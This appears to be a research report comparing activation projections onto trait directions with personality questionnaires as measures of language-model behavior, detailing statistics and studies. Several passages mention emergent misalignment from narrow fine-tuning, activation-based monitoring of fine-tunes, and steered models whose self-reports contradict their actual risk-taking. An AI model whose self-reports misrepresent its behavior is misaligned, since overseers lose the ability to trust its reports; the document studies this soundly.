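# Do activation projections or questionnaires track a language model's behavior more closely?

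## What projections, questionnaires and behavior ratings measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in how they tend to respond. Some flatter users or invent facts more often than others, and a few become hostile after unusual training. Researchers call these tendencies traits. They have also borrowed the Big Five traits from human psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

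Researchers can measure a trait in a language model in three ways. They can measure how far the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, lie along a direction associated with the trait. They can also give the model a questionnaire about itself, or have someone rate what it does. Behavior ratings come closest to what most people want to know, but they are slow and expensive to repeat, so it matters whether projections or questionnaires track behavior more closely. No known study has tested both against behavior on the same sample of models. The evidence therefore has to be combined from separate studies, which requires being clear about what each number measures.

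### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the model keeps a list of numbers at each position in the text, each layer adds to those numbers, and a final step converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

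An activation is the list as it stands at one token, after one layer. Specialists call the running list the residual stream. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which one activation holds 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. Mathematically, an activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The calculations are the same in two dimensions, which are easier to picture, so the examples below use two.

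### Base models, chat models and fine-tunes

A base model is trained only to continue text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as giving a model the ability to play many characters, since predicting a text often means predicting what some character would say next. Developers then turn the base model into a chat model by training it further to play one character by default, a helpful assistant. The open model OLMo 3 went through this further training in three steps: supervised training on example conversations, optimization on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

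A fine-tune is a model trained further on a narrow dataset, and its parent is the model it started from. Nghiem's group, for instance, trained chat models on sets of 1,000 examples of bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Such training can produce emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior well outside the subject of the training data.

Researchers can use a questionnaire to try to measure a chat model's default character. A base model has no default character, so its answers are plausible continuations of the questionnaire's text.

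### Building a trait direction

In this report, a "trait direction" is a direction in activation space that separates responses showing a trait from responses that do not. Chen and colleagues called this a "persona vector" in 2025, and later papers credit them with the usual method for finding it.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied the recipe to altruism in a model called Qwen 2.5-7B. They started from a one-sentence description of altruistic responses and had a second model write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. Each dilemma then went to Qwen ten times, five times behind an instruction that encouraged altruism and five times behind one that encouraged self-interest. One of the altruistic instructions calls for helping others "even when it involves personal sacrifice, cost, or risk to yourself"; its opposite tells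 the model to put its own benefit first. (Many papers place such instructions in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's message and sets the model's role.)

Models do not always do as instructed, so Sun and Zhang filtered the responses. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each one from 0 to 100 for altruism, and they kept only the pairs in which the altruistic instruction had produced a rating of at least 50 and the selfish one a rating below 50. They ran the surviving responses back through Qwen, recorded the activation at every token of each response, and averaged over the tokens. The trait direction is the mean activation of the altruistic responses minus the mean activation of the selfish ones:

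v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Many researchers, Nghiem's group among them, then divide v by its own length, which keeps the direction and discards the size:

d = v / ‖v‖

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the altruistic responses averaged (4, 5) while the selfish ones averaged (1, 1). The difference v is (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing v by its length gives d = (0.6, 0.8).

The calculation gives one direction per layer, so researchers have to choose a layer. Nghiem and colleagues used steering, adding each candidate direction to the model's activations while it wrote, and favored a layer where this changed the responses strongly without making them incoherent. Sun and Zhang chose layer 20 of 28 because its effects were stable and easy to interpret.

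Base models need a different set-up because they have not learned to follow a system prompt. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with a description of a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and turned the user's question into a situation that Alex faces. They then did the subtraction in the same way.

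This way of building directions has two weaknesses. First, the subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets of responses. If the altruistic answers are also longer or warmer, d will point partly toward length and warmth. Second, directions for different traits overlap. Nghiem's group built seven, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and found that they were not at right angles to one another, so a change along one also changes the projections onto others. The group advises reading the seven together, not as separate probes for seven traits.

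The other weakness is that the recipe needs examples of the trait, which a model may refuse to write. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract a direction for "evil" from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write the evil responses, so they had no positive examples from which to compute the direction.

### Reading a projection

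With d in hand, the projection of an activation h is the dot product

s = h · d

which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up. For h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), s = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Geometrically, s is how far h reaches along the direction d. An activation of (1, −2) would give 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, which lies on the side of the responses without the trait.

The projection has no natural unit, so 2.0 can't be read as an amount of altruism. If the researcher had used v = (3, 4) without dividing by its length, the same activation would have scored 10. Sun and Zhang didn't divide by length, so their projections are on a different scale from those of a paper that does. The size of activations also varies between models. Nghiem's group found a range of about 80 to 1 across the models they compared, and had to divide by each model's typical activation length before comparing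 them. Moskvoretskii's group had the same problem within a single model, whose activations changed scale during training.

A projection's zero point is no more meaningful than its unit. Activations carry a lot of information besides traits. When Lu's group measured ordinary chat responses in three models, the main dimensions along which characters differ accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation, and they think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the response. This other information also projects onto d, so s = 0 means only that h is at right angles to d, not that the trait is absent. Sun and Zhang ran into this problem when their model's projections onto the altruism direction were about as low with no instruction as with selfish instructions. They could not tell whether the model is selfish by default or whether their direction registers altruism but not its opposite.

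A projection supports comparisons between two responses, or between the same model before and after a change. The result also depends on where the researcher takes the reading. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the prompt, and averaged over the response. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes its directions from the same three places. Lu's group averaged over each of the model's turns and tracked the reading through a whole conversation. A reading at the end of the prompt comes before the model writes anything, so it can serve as a forecast. A reading on the response comes from text that a judge could have rated directly, so a match with the judge's rating is much less impressive.

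For a fine-tune, the quantity of interest is usually the shift from the parent. Nghiem's group fixed the directions before training began. Every ten training steps they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations at the last prompt token, projected that average, and subtracted the parent's value:

Δs = s(fine-tune) − s(parent)

If the parent's average activation is (2, 1) and the fine-tune's is (3, 2), the projection rises from 2.0 to 3.4, so Δs = 1.4. The subtraction sets the parent as the scale's zero but does not give the scale a unit.

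### Scoring a questionnaire

A self-report is any answer a model gives about itself, from a single rating to a full questionnaire. The personality questionnaires come almost unchanged from human psychology. Frising and Balcells used one with 50 statements, and the model had to pick an answer to each on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Two statements from their study, both about extraversion, show the scoring:

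- "I am the life of the party."
- "I don't talk a lot."

The "life of the party" statement is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement counts toward extraversion, while the other is reverse-keyed, so agreement counts against extraversion. Answers are coded from 1 to 5, and the scorer subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6 before adding up the total. An extravert who answers 5 to the first statement and 1 to the second gets 5 + (6 − 1) = 10, the maximum, and an introvert who answers 1 and 5 gets 1 + (6 − 5) = 2, the minimum.

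Questionnaires include statements worded both ways to offset acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a survey proposes. A model that answers 5 to everything scores 5 + 1 = 6 on these two statements, the middle of the range. If both statements were forward-keyed, it would score 10, the maximum for extraversion. On a questionnaire with eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed statements, it would score 42 out of 50. These totals depend only on the mix of statements and give no information about the model's extraversion.

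Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the problem down as a formula. Each answer x is the midpoint of the scale m, plus the trait θ measured from that midpoint, plus a response bias b, plus noise:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here k is +1 for a forward-keyed statement and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait changes sign between the two kinds of statement and the bias does not, which makes it possible to pull them apart. Write F for the average raw answer to the forward-keyed statements and R for the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones. The trait estimate is then m + (F − R)/2, and the bias estimate is (F + R)/2 − m. With m = 3, the two extraversion statements give:

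| Answers (forward, reverse) | Questionnaire score (2 to 10) | Trait estimate (1 to 5) | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 5, 3 | 8 | 4 | +1 |
| 5, 5 | 6 | 3 | +2 |
| 1, 1 | 6 | 3 | −2 |

A balanced questionnaire keeps the bias from inflating the total, but it cannot recover a trait that the answers never expressed. The last two rows look like moderate extraversion. A model that gave a considered 3 to both statements would look the same, except in the bias column.

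Models answer this way often enough for it to matter. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 chat models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. As expected, people who agreed more with the forward-keyed statements agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones. Models that agreed more with the forward-keyed statements also agreed more with the reverse-keyed ones, on all five traits. The researchers estimate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. The result hardly changed when they kept only reverse-keyed statements without a "not", which suggests that models aren't merely misreading negation. Commercial models, including Claude and GPT-5.4 versions, showed less bias than open ones but still showed some.

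Psychologists usually check a questionnaire by testing whether answers to a scale's items correlate, commonly with Cronbach's alpha, but this check does not catch the problem. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, Meyer's group got alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 from the models, values normally taken as proof of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, the agreement between items fell to roughly zero.

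Some models in Meyer's sample leaned toward the top of the scale and others toward the bottom, so "acquiescence" is not quite the right word for the bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found five chat models leaning away from agreement on English questions about legal texts. One of them, Mistral-24B, chose the second of two named options 690 times out of 3,394, but when Braun reworded the same questions as yes-or-no questions about the first option, it answered "no" 2,088 times. Braun concludes that the models favor the word "no" whatever it implies, but his counts fit a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes at least as well. When the question was "do you disagree that…", so that "no" meant accepting the first option, Mistral answered "no" only 734 times, although it had chosen that option 2,704 times under the neutral wording. That looks more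 like rejecting the proposal than favoring the word "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". These were factual and logical questions, not self-descriptions, but the results give little reason to expect one correction to suit every model.

Even an unbiased answer to some questionnaire items would be hard to interpret. Meyer's group mention "I like to go to parties", which presupposes a body and a social life.

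### Rating what a model does

Enacted behavior is what a model does in a task, as opposed to what it reports about itself. Researchers commonly measure it with a judge score. A second language model receives the question, the response and a description of the trait, and returns a number from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100 (strongly present). Researchers often ask for a separate coherence score, because a model pushed too hard toward a trait can produce gibberish, which is not evidence about any trait. Sun and Zhang's coherence instruction assigns 0 to text that is not valid English, 50 to rambling and 100 to an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question, even if the answer is wrong.

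How a study summarizes these scores affects what it can detect. If three of ten responses score 100 for malice and the other seven score 0, the average is 30, the same as if all ten were mildly malicious and scored 30. Counting the responses past a cutoff distinguishes the two cases. Nghiem's group does this for emergent misalignment by reporting the percentage of responses that score below 30 for alignment with human interests.

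A judge is also a model and can be wrong, so the standard precaution is to add a second judge. Zeng and colleagues had two judges score the same responses on three traits and got similar curves. In the Nghiem study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on whether each of the 36 test fine-tunes was dangerous or safe, though they agreed less well on individual responses. Two judges can still make the same mistakes. Sun and Zhang point out another problem in their own work, where GPT-4.1-mini both selected the responses used to derive the altruism direction and scored the behavior they compared it with.

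In some tasks, the model's choice is a firmer measure of behavior. Sun and Zhang had their model play economic games, including one in which it receives $100 and decides how much to give another player. Recording that amount requires no judgment about tone. A model can write warmly about generosity while giving away very little, so a judge's score and the choice are separate measures of behavior even when both come from the same response.

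### Three comparisons

Behavior, whether rated by a judge or measured through the model's choices, is the standard for evaluating the other two measures. Comparing projections with behavior tests whether responses or models that project further along a trait direction also show more of the trait. Comparing self-reports with behavior tests whether a model that rates itself agreeable behaves agreeably.

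Researchers also pair projections with self-reports, and it is easy to read too much into agreement between them. Frising and Balcells, for example, fitted their trait directions to questionnaire scores by regression, which links the two measures from the start. Even without such a link, a projection and a self-report can agree closely and both fail to match what the model does, because neither measures behavior directly.

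## Designing a fair comparison of the two measures

To compare the two measures fairly, a researcher correlates activation projections and questionnaire scores separately with the same behavior in the same models. The researcher then tests whether the difference between the two correlations is larger than expected by chance.

A correlation, or r, describes how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line and 0 when there is no linear trend. For paired values x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ,

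r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Doubling every x, or adding 10 to every x, leaves r unchanged. Projections have no natural unit or zero point, so r suits them as long as all the projections in the sample are on the same scale.

The researcher first has to choose a criterion, the measure of behavior with which both activation projections and questionnaire scores will be correlated. The researcher then has to decide what varies across the sample, what counts as one observation, how many observations to collect and which test to run.

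### The criterion

Behavior in a single task is a weak test of a general trait, because the same model behaves differently in different tasks. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares questionnaire scores with behavior in the same models, using the same psychological scales for both. The two differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. But behavior had an average range of 23.4 points across four kinds of task, which included making first-person decisions, giving advice and carrying out instructions. A measure that matched a model's behavior in one kind of task could easily fail to match it in another. Researchers should either average over several kinds of task or claim to predict behavior in only one.

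A behavioral test can favor the questionnaire if the two share a format. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that some tests of behavior are still structured much like questionnaires. If the behavioral test is a set of multiple-choice dilemmas, a model that tends to pick the first option may do so on both the test and the questionnaire, and the two scores will correlate for a reason unrelated to the trait.

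The comparison can favor the projection if the same judge filters the responses used to compute the trait direction and later scores the model's behavior. Suppose the judge tends to mistake warmth for altruism. The filter then keeps warm responses in the altruistic set and discards cool ones, so the direction points partly toward warmth. When scoring behavior, the judge also gives warm responses high marks. Projections and judge scores then agree partly because of the judge's error, which doesn't raise the questionnaire's agreement with those scores in the same way.

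A hypothetical example illustrates how large this circularity could be. Suppose altruism and warmth are independent and have equal variance across models, and the judge's score equals altruism plus half of warmth. A direction that measured only warmth would correlate 0.45 with the judge's scores and 0 with altruism.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to build their directions and to evaluate them. They had two people check its ratings for the trait "evil" on 30 pairs of responses, and the two agreed with it on 28 and 29 of them. But each pair contained one response that GPT-4.1-mini had scored below 20 and one that it had scored above 70, so the check covered only easy cases and not the smaller differences that a correlation also depends on.

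A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of steering personality, repeated its validation with judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and reported the same broad patterns from all three. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used a judge, with expert checks, to select internal features for the Big Five traits in one model, but tested those features on separate benchmarks. In one benchmark, the model advises a user by choosing among set options, so the researchers could count its choices without using a judge.

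Scoring behavior with LLM judges could also favor the questionnaire, because the judges may share mistakes with the models that answer it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found that, on one of five traits, self-reports correlated 0.53 with LLM judges' scores but only 0.18 with human ratings. Contreras calls this result suggestive because it rests on a single uncorrected test. Even so, human ratings or the model's own choices are a safer criterion than LLM judges' scores.

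### Separate conversations and matching scales

The researcher should take the three measurements in separate conversations, because answering a questionnaire can change how a model behaves later in the same conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that models tended to adopt a policy after merely answering questions about it.

Asking a model questions also changes its projections. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tracked the activations of eight models along directions for states such as wellbeing. Readings at the start of an answer to a rating question differed from those at the start of an ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response shifted the readings just as much. A projection taken while a model fills in a questionnaire therefore partly reflects the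 questioning itself.

The questionnaire should also be about as specific as the trait direction. In the honesty task from Kocielnik and colleagues' questionnaire study, a scale about attitudes to that task correlated 0.67 with behavior when the model answered the scale and did the task in one conversation. The best Big Five trait reached about 0.06 under the same conditions. If a researcher compares an honesty direction with a broad Big Five scale and the direction tracks behavior more closely, the reason may be that the scale was broad.

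### What varies across the sample

A correlation needs variation, and the researcher can get it from prompts, steering, fine-tunes or whole models. Each source answers a different question.

Varying the prompts tests whether a measure tracks the role that a model is playing. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had each of 13 models play 275 characters. They compared each character's agreeableness on a questionnaire with how often the model endorsed users' opinions in that role. A strong correlation across characters provides little evidence about the model's default character.

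Varying the strength of steering gives the projection an advantage by arithmetic. Steering adds a multiple α of the direction d to the activation h. Since d has length 1, the new projection is

(h + αd) · d = h · d + α

When a researcher steers a model by adding αd to the activations at one layer, the projection at that layer rises by exactly α, regardless of how the model behaves. In the two-number example from the previous section, h = (2, 1) projects to 2.0 on d = (0.6, 0.8). Adding 3d moves h to (3.8, 3.4), which projects to 5.0. If behavior changes steadily with α, it will therefore correlate with the projection. That correlation shows that the direction can influence behavior, but not that projections would identify the more altruistic of two unsteered models.

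Fine-tunes of one parent are closer to practical use, since people often want to know whether training has changed a model. The researcher can also use the parent's direction for all of them. But two fine-tunes on the same dataset will resemble each other, so they are not fully independent evidence. To address this, Nghiem and colleagues left out one training dataset at a time when calibrating their detector, then tested it on that dataset.

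Projections are hardest to use when comparing whole models, because each model has its own activation space. Researchers have to build a direction in each model and then put the results on a common scale, whereas questionnaire answers already share a scale of 1 to 5. Martorell and Bianchi standardized each model's projections by subtracting that model's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This works for following one model through a conversation, but it sets every model's average to zero, which removes the differences needed to compare models.

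One possible alternative is to locate a model's ordinary projection s between its averages under anti-trait and pro-trait instructions, s⁻ and s⁺:

(s − s⁻) / (s⁺ − s⁻)

A model scores 0 if its projection is as low as when it is told to avoid the trait, and 1 if it is as high as when it is told to show the trait. The weakness is that models resisting the instruction to show the trait get a shorter scale. If projections track behavior poorly in comparisons between whole models, the scaling may be at fault rather than the directions.

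### How pooling misleads

In a hypothetical example, a researcher collects six responses from one model, three with a prompt that discourages the trait and three with a prompt that encourages it.

| Prompt | Projections | Judge scores | r within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-trait | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 13, 10 | 0 |
| Pro-trait | 7, 8, 9 | 80, 83, 80 | 0 |
| All six together | | | 0.96 |

Within the anti-trait prompt, the projections differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and the judge scores differ from theirs by −1, 2 and −1. The products are 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 0. The products for the pro-trait prompt also add up to 0. In this example, when two responses to the same prompt are compared, the one with the higher projection is no more likely to get the higher judge score.

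The pooled correlation of 0.96 comes entirely from the prompts, which shifted both measures a lot. With only two prompts, a high figure is nearly guaranteed. A straight line passes through any two points, so the correlation between the averages of two conditions is always 1 or −1, provided the averages differ. Pooling is fine for identifying which prompt the model received, but most readers will assume a correlation of 0.96 means more than that.

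The simplest remedy is to subtract each condition's average from its values before calculating r. A regression can also estimate both relationships at once. If x̄_c is the average projection in a condition, the researcher fits

judge score = a + b₁ · x̄_c + b₂ · (x − x̄_c)

In the example, b₁ is 70/6, or about 11.7 judge points per unit of projection, and b₂ is 0. Kocielnik, Han and their coauthors ran this kind of regression as a check. Their main results were correlations within each model, from about 54 runs that differed in the system prompt, the random seed and how randomly the model chose words.

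The same problem arises when the conditions are models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) examines separately whether self-reports rank different models correctly and whether a single model's stronger agreement with a statement goes with more of the matching behavior. The relationship within models was inconsistent, and for several traits stronger agreement went with less of the behavior. Someone choosing between models needs the correlation across models, with each model as one observation, but monitoring a deployed model requires the correlation across that model's responses.

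### Sample size and the test

If the unit of analysis is the model, giving 100 prompts to each of 20 models yields 20 observations, not 2,000. Extra prompts make each model's average more precise but don't increase the number of observations.

In an invented example with 20 models, projections correlate 0.70 with behavior and questionnaire scores correlate 0.40. The first correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.001, where p is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the true correlation were zero), and the second is not (p ≈ 0.08). These results don't show that projections are better, because nobody has tested the difference between the two correlations. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, call it a fallacy to infer a difference this way.

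The test has to allow for the fact that both correlations come from the same models and share a criterion. If a few models happened to get unusual behavior scores, both correlations would shift. A test designed for two separate groups ignores this. Williams's test, a standard choice for dependent correlations, also uses the correlation between the two predictors. Write r_pb for projection and behavior, r_qb for questionnaire and behavior, and r_pq for projection and questionnaire. With n models,

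t = (r_pb − r_qb) · √{ (n − 1)(1 + r_pq) / [ 2|R|(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r_pq)³ ] }

where r̄ is the average of r_pb and r_qb, and

|R| = 1 − r_pb² − r_qb² − r_pq² + 2 · r_pb · r_qb · r_pq

The researcher compares t with the t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. If r_pq is 0.30, then |R| is 0.428, and the result depends on the number of models:

| Models | Williams's t | p | 95% interval for the gap of 0.30 |
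|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.45 | about 0.17 | −0.12 to 0.76 |
| 60 | 2.64 | about 0.01 | 0.07 to 0.55 |

The intervals use Zou's method, which Diedenhofen and Musch include in their free software. With 20 models, the interval runs from a slight advantage for the questionnaire to a very large advantage for projections. An observed gap of this size becomes significant only with at least 37 models, and a study with 37 models would detect a true gap of 0.30 only about half the time. Wrongly entering 2,000 as the sample size would give a t of 15.6.

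The result also depends on the correlation between the two predictors. If r_pq were 0.60 instead of 0.30, t for 20 models would rise to 1.91, because the difference between the predictors' correlations with behavior can be estimated more precisely when the predictors are more strongly correlated with each other. Readers can't run the test if a paper omits this third correlation.

Steiger's test serves the same purpose as Williams's, and the choice between them rarely matters. Diedenhofen and Musch demonstrate nine such tests on a fictional dataset of 291 people, and the p-values all fall between 0.0052 and 0.0061.

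Both tests assume independent observations, but models from one developer often resemble each other. To account for this, the researcher can use a cluster bootstrap, which involves drawing whole model families at random with replacement, recalculating the gap, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) does the same with personas, drawing 5,000 samples so that repeated measurements of one persona aren't counted as independent evidence.

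Neither test corrects for trying many versions of one measure and keeping the best. Researchers can compute a projection at many layers and reading positions, while a questionnaire usually gives one score per trait. With 20 models, the correlation between behavior and an unrelated measure has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the best of ten independent, unrelated measures would reach about 0.35 on average. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the inflation is smaller, but it still favors projections. Choosing the layer and position on separate data avoids this problem.

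### Unreliable scores and narrow ranges

Noise in a measure lowers its correlations with other measures. A measure's reliability is the correlation it would have with a repeat of itself, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. A researcher can estimate the reliability of behavior ratings by randomly splitting each model's ratings into halves and correlating the halves across models. This correlation, r, understates the reliability of the full set because each half has fewer ratings, so the Spearman–Brown formula corrects it to 2r/(1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.45, the full set's estimated reliability is 0.62.

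Spearman's correction then estimates what the correlation between two measures would be without noise:

corrected r = r_xy / √(r_xx · r_yy)

where r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities. Noise in the criterion lowers both correlations by the same factor, so it can't change which measure comes out ahead. It can make both look worse than they are. The human ratings in the study by Contreras had reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62, which capped the correlations that his questionnaire could reach at 0.55 to 0.78.

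Noise in only one of the predictors does distort the comparison. If the reliability is 0.81 for behavior, 1.00 for projections and 0.49 for the questionnaire, the invented correlations of 0.70 and 0.40 become 0.78 and 0.63 after correction, so about half of the original gap came from noise in the questionnaire. The uncorrected figure is more relevant to someone who has to use the questionnaire as it stands, because they will get the noise too. The corrected figure helps in deciding whether more items or repeated runs would be worthwhile.

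The correction does not remove a consistent bias. For instance, a researcher who uses Cronbach's alpha as the reliability of an unbalanced questionnaire will count the response bias that Meyer's group found as part of the trait.

A narrow range can also lower correlations. In the study by Shah and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 0.6B endorsed users' opinions 100% of the time whatever character it played. This left no variation for agreeableness to predict, and r was 0.005. In Llama 3.1 8B, where endorsement varied, r was 0.87. Low variation doesn't always push r toward zero, though. GPT-OSS 20B varied very little in how often it agreed and still had a correlation of −0.48. When a criterion hardly varies, minor influences can account for most of the remaining variation.

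If r is the correlation in a broad sample, and a narrower sample has only a fraction u of the spread in the predictor, the expected correlation is

r · u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. With invented values of r = 0.70 and u = 0.5, the result is 0.44, although the relationship hasn't changed.

This makes it risky to compare results from different papers. A study of projections may include models that researchers have pushed to extremes, while a study of questionnaires may cover commercial assistants that are all fairly polite. The projection study will tend to find the higher correlation even if the two measures are equally good.

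### Whether one measure adds to the other

A weaker measure can still be worth having if it carries different information. The way to find out is to predict behavior from both measures together and see how much better the prediction gets. With two predictors, the share of the variation in behavior that they explain is

R² = (r_pb² + r_qb² − 2 · r_pb · r_qb · r_pq) / (1 − r_pq²)

Suppose projections correlate 0.70 with behavior, questionnaire scores correlate 0.40 with behavior, and the two measures correlate 0.30 with each other. Together they explain 53% of the variance in behavior (R² = 0.53). Projections alone explain 49%, so the questionnaire adds 4 percentage points. The questionnaire alone explains 16%, so projections add 37 points. The questionnaire's contribution would be statistically significant with 60 models (p ≈ 0.03) but not with 20 (p ≈ 0.25).

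How much the questionnaire adds to the projections depends on how strongly the two measures correlate. If that correlation (r_pq) were 0.57 instead of 0.30, the questionnaire would add almost nothing, because its correlation of 0.40 with behavior would follow from its overlap with the projections, which correlate with behavior at 0.70 (0.70 × 0.57 ≈ 0.40).

Both measures might also be tracking something broader than the trait, such as general niceness. Measuring several traits can reveal this, because a projection onto the altruism direction should correlate more strongly with altruistic behavior than with, say, honest behavior. Psychologists call a systematic version of this check a multitrait-multimethod analysis. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* applies it to models playing assigned personas. Different ways of measuring the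 same trait correlated significantly in 99% of tests, but only 68% of tests also showed that these correlations were higher than those between different traits, whether measured by the same method or different ones. Agreement between methods is therefore not enough to show that a measure is specific to one trait.

### The closest existing study

No study compares the two measures directly. The closest evidence is a steering experiment in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026). They added the same directions to the activations of four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the models answered two questionnaires and while they played two games in which the player decides how far to pursue a reward at the risk of losing it.

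The team built its directions in nine ways and counted an effect only if it was far larger than the effects of random directions. The results depended on where the direction came from:

| Source of the direction | Clear effect on behavior | Clear effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker or a Big Five profile | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
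| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

The descriptions in the top row include one direction the team made with the persona-vector recipe, using responses the model wrote while playing a bold or a cautious character. If the pattern carried over from steering to measurement, projections onto such directions would track models' self-descriptions better than their behavior.

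The steering result may not carry over to projections, because steering tests whether a direction changes behavior, while a projection only has to vary with behavior. A barometer predicts rain even though moving its needle has no effect on the weather. The experiment also covers only one trait, and four models are far too few for a useful correlation across models, since Williams's test would have only one degree of freedom.

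The directions built from the models' own choices owe much of their success to the match between how the team built and tested them. On the other game, they kept only 7% of their effect. The instruction-based directions relied on surface cues such as a preference for larger quantities. When the team removed these cues, the directions kept 32% of their effect on behavior. Tests of projections should therefore include a task that was not used to build the direction.

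Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a direction that moved behavior with one that moved questionnaire answers. When they applied the two with opposing effects, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. So we can't assume that a questionnaire's correlation with behavior in ordinary models will hold in a model that someone has tampered with.

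### A checklist

For planning a comparison, or judging someone else's:

- Use the same models, the same criterion and the same range of behavior for both measures.
- Choose a criterion that doesn't depend on the judge that filtered the responses behind the trait direction. Human ratings or recorded choices are best.
- Test behavior on a task that played no part in building the direction, and preferably on several kinds of task.
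- Take the projection, the questionnaire and the behavior in separate conversations.
- Match the questionnaire to the direction in specificity, and balance its forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.
- State whether prompts, steering, fine-tunes or whole models supply the variation, and don't generalize from one to another.
- Fix the layer, the reading position and the scaling before looking at the criterion.
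- Report correlations within conditions as well as any pooled figure.
- Count models, not responses, if the claim is about models, and allow for related models.
- Report all three correlations, with a test of dependent correlations and an interval for the gap.
- Report each measure's reliability and spread, and give uncorrected correlations alongside corrected ones.
- Check how much each measure adds to the other, and whether it predicts the intended trait better than other traits.

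## Checking projections against judged responses and actual choices

The simplest way to test a projection is to change one chat model's behavior with prompts or steering rather than retraining, which keeps all the readings on one scale. In these tests, projections usually rise when a prompt asks for the trait. It is less certain that they track how much the behavior changes, partly because most studies compare them with a judge's rating of the text, and few compare them with the model's actual choices.

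### Altruism in six games

Sun and Zhang set out to record a projection, a judge's rating and a choice for each response, which makes their study the best place to start. Qwen 2.5-7B played six games, and in each it had to make a decision and briefly justify it:

- **Dictator Game:** the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say.
- **Trust Game:** the model sends up to $100, the sum triples on the way, and the other player decides how much to return.
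- **Ultimatum Game:** the model proposes a split of $100. If the other player rejects it, both get nothing.
- **Apology Game:** the model has already caused the other player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation.
- **Overfishing:** both players take fish from a lake, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 between them.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

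They sampled 50 responses per game across eleven conditions: five instructions that encouraged altruism, five that encouraged self-interest, and no instruction. For each response, they recorded its projection onto the altruism direction, the altruism rating GPT-4.1-mini gave it, and the decision, such as the number of dollars given.

Altruistic instructions raised both the ratings and the projections. Under these instructions, games with higher ratings also had larger projections. Selfish instructions made little difference to either measure compared with no instruction.

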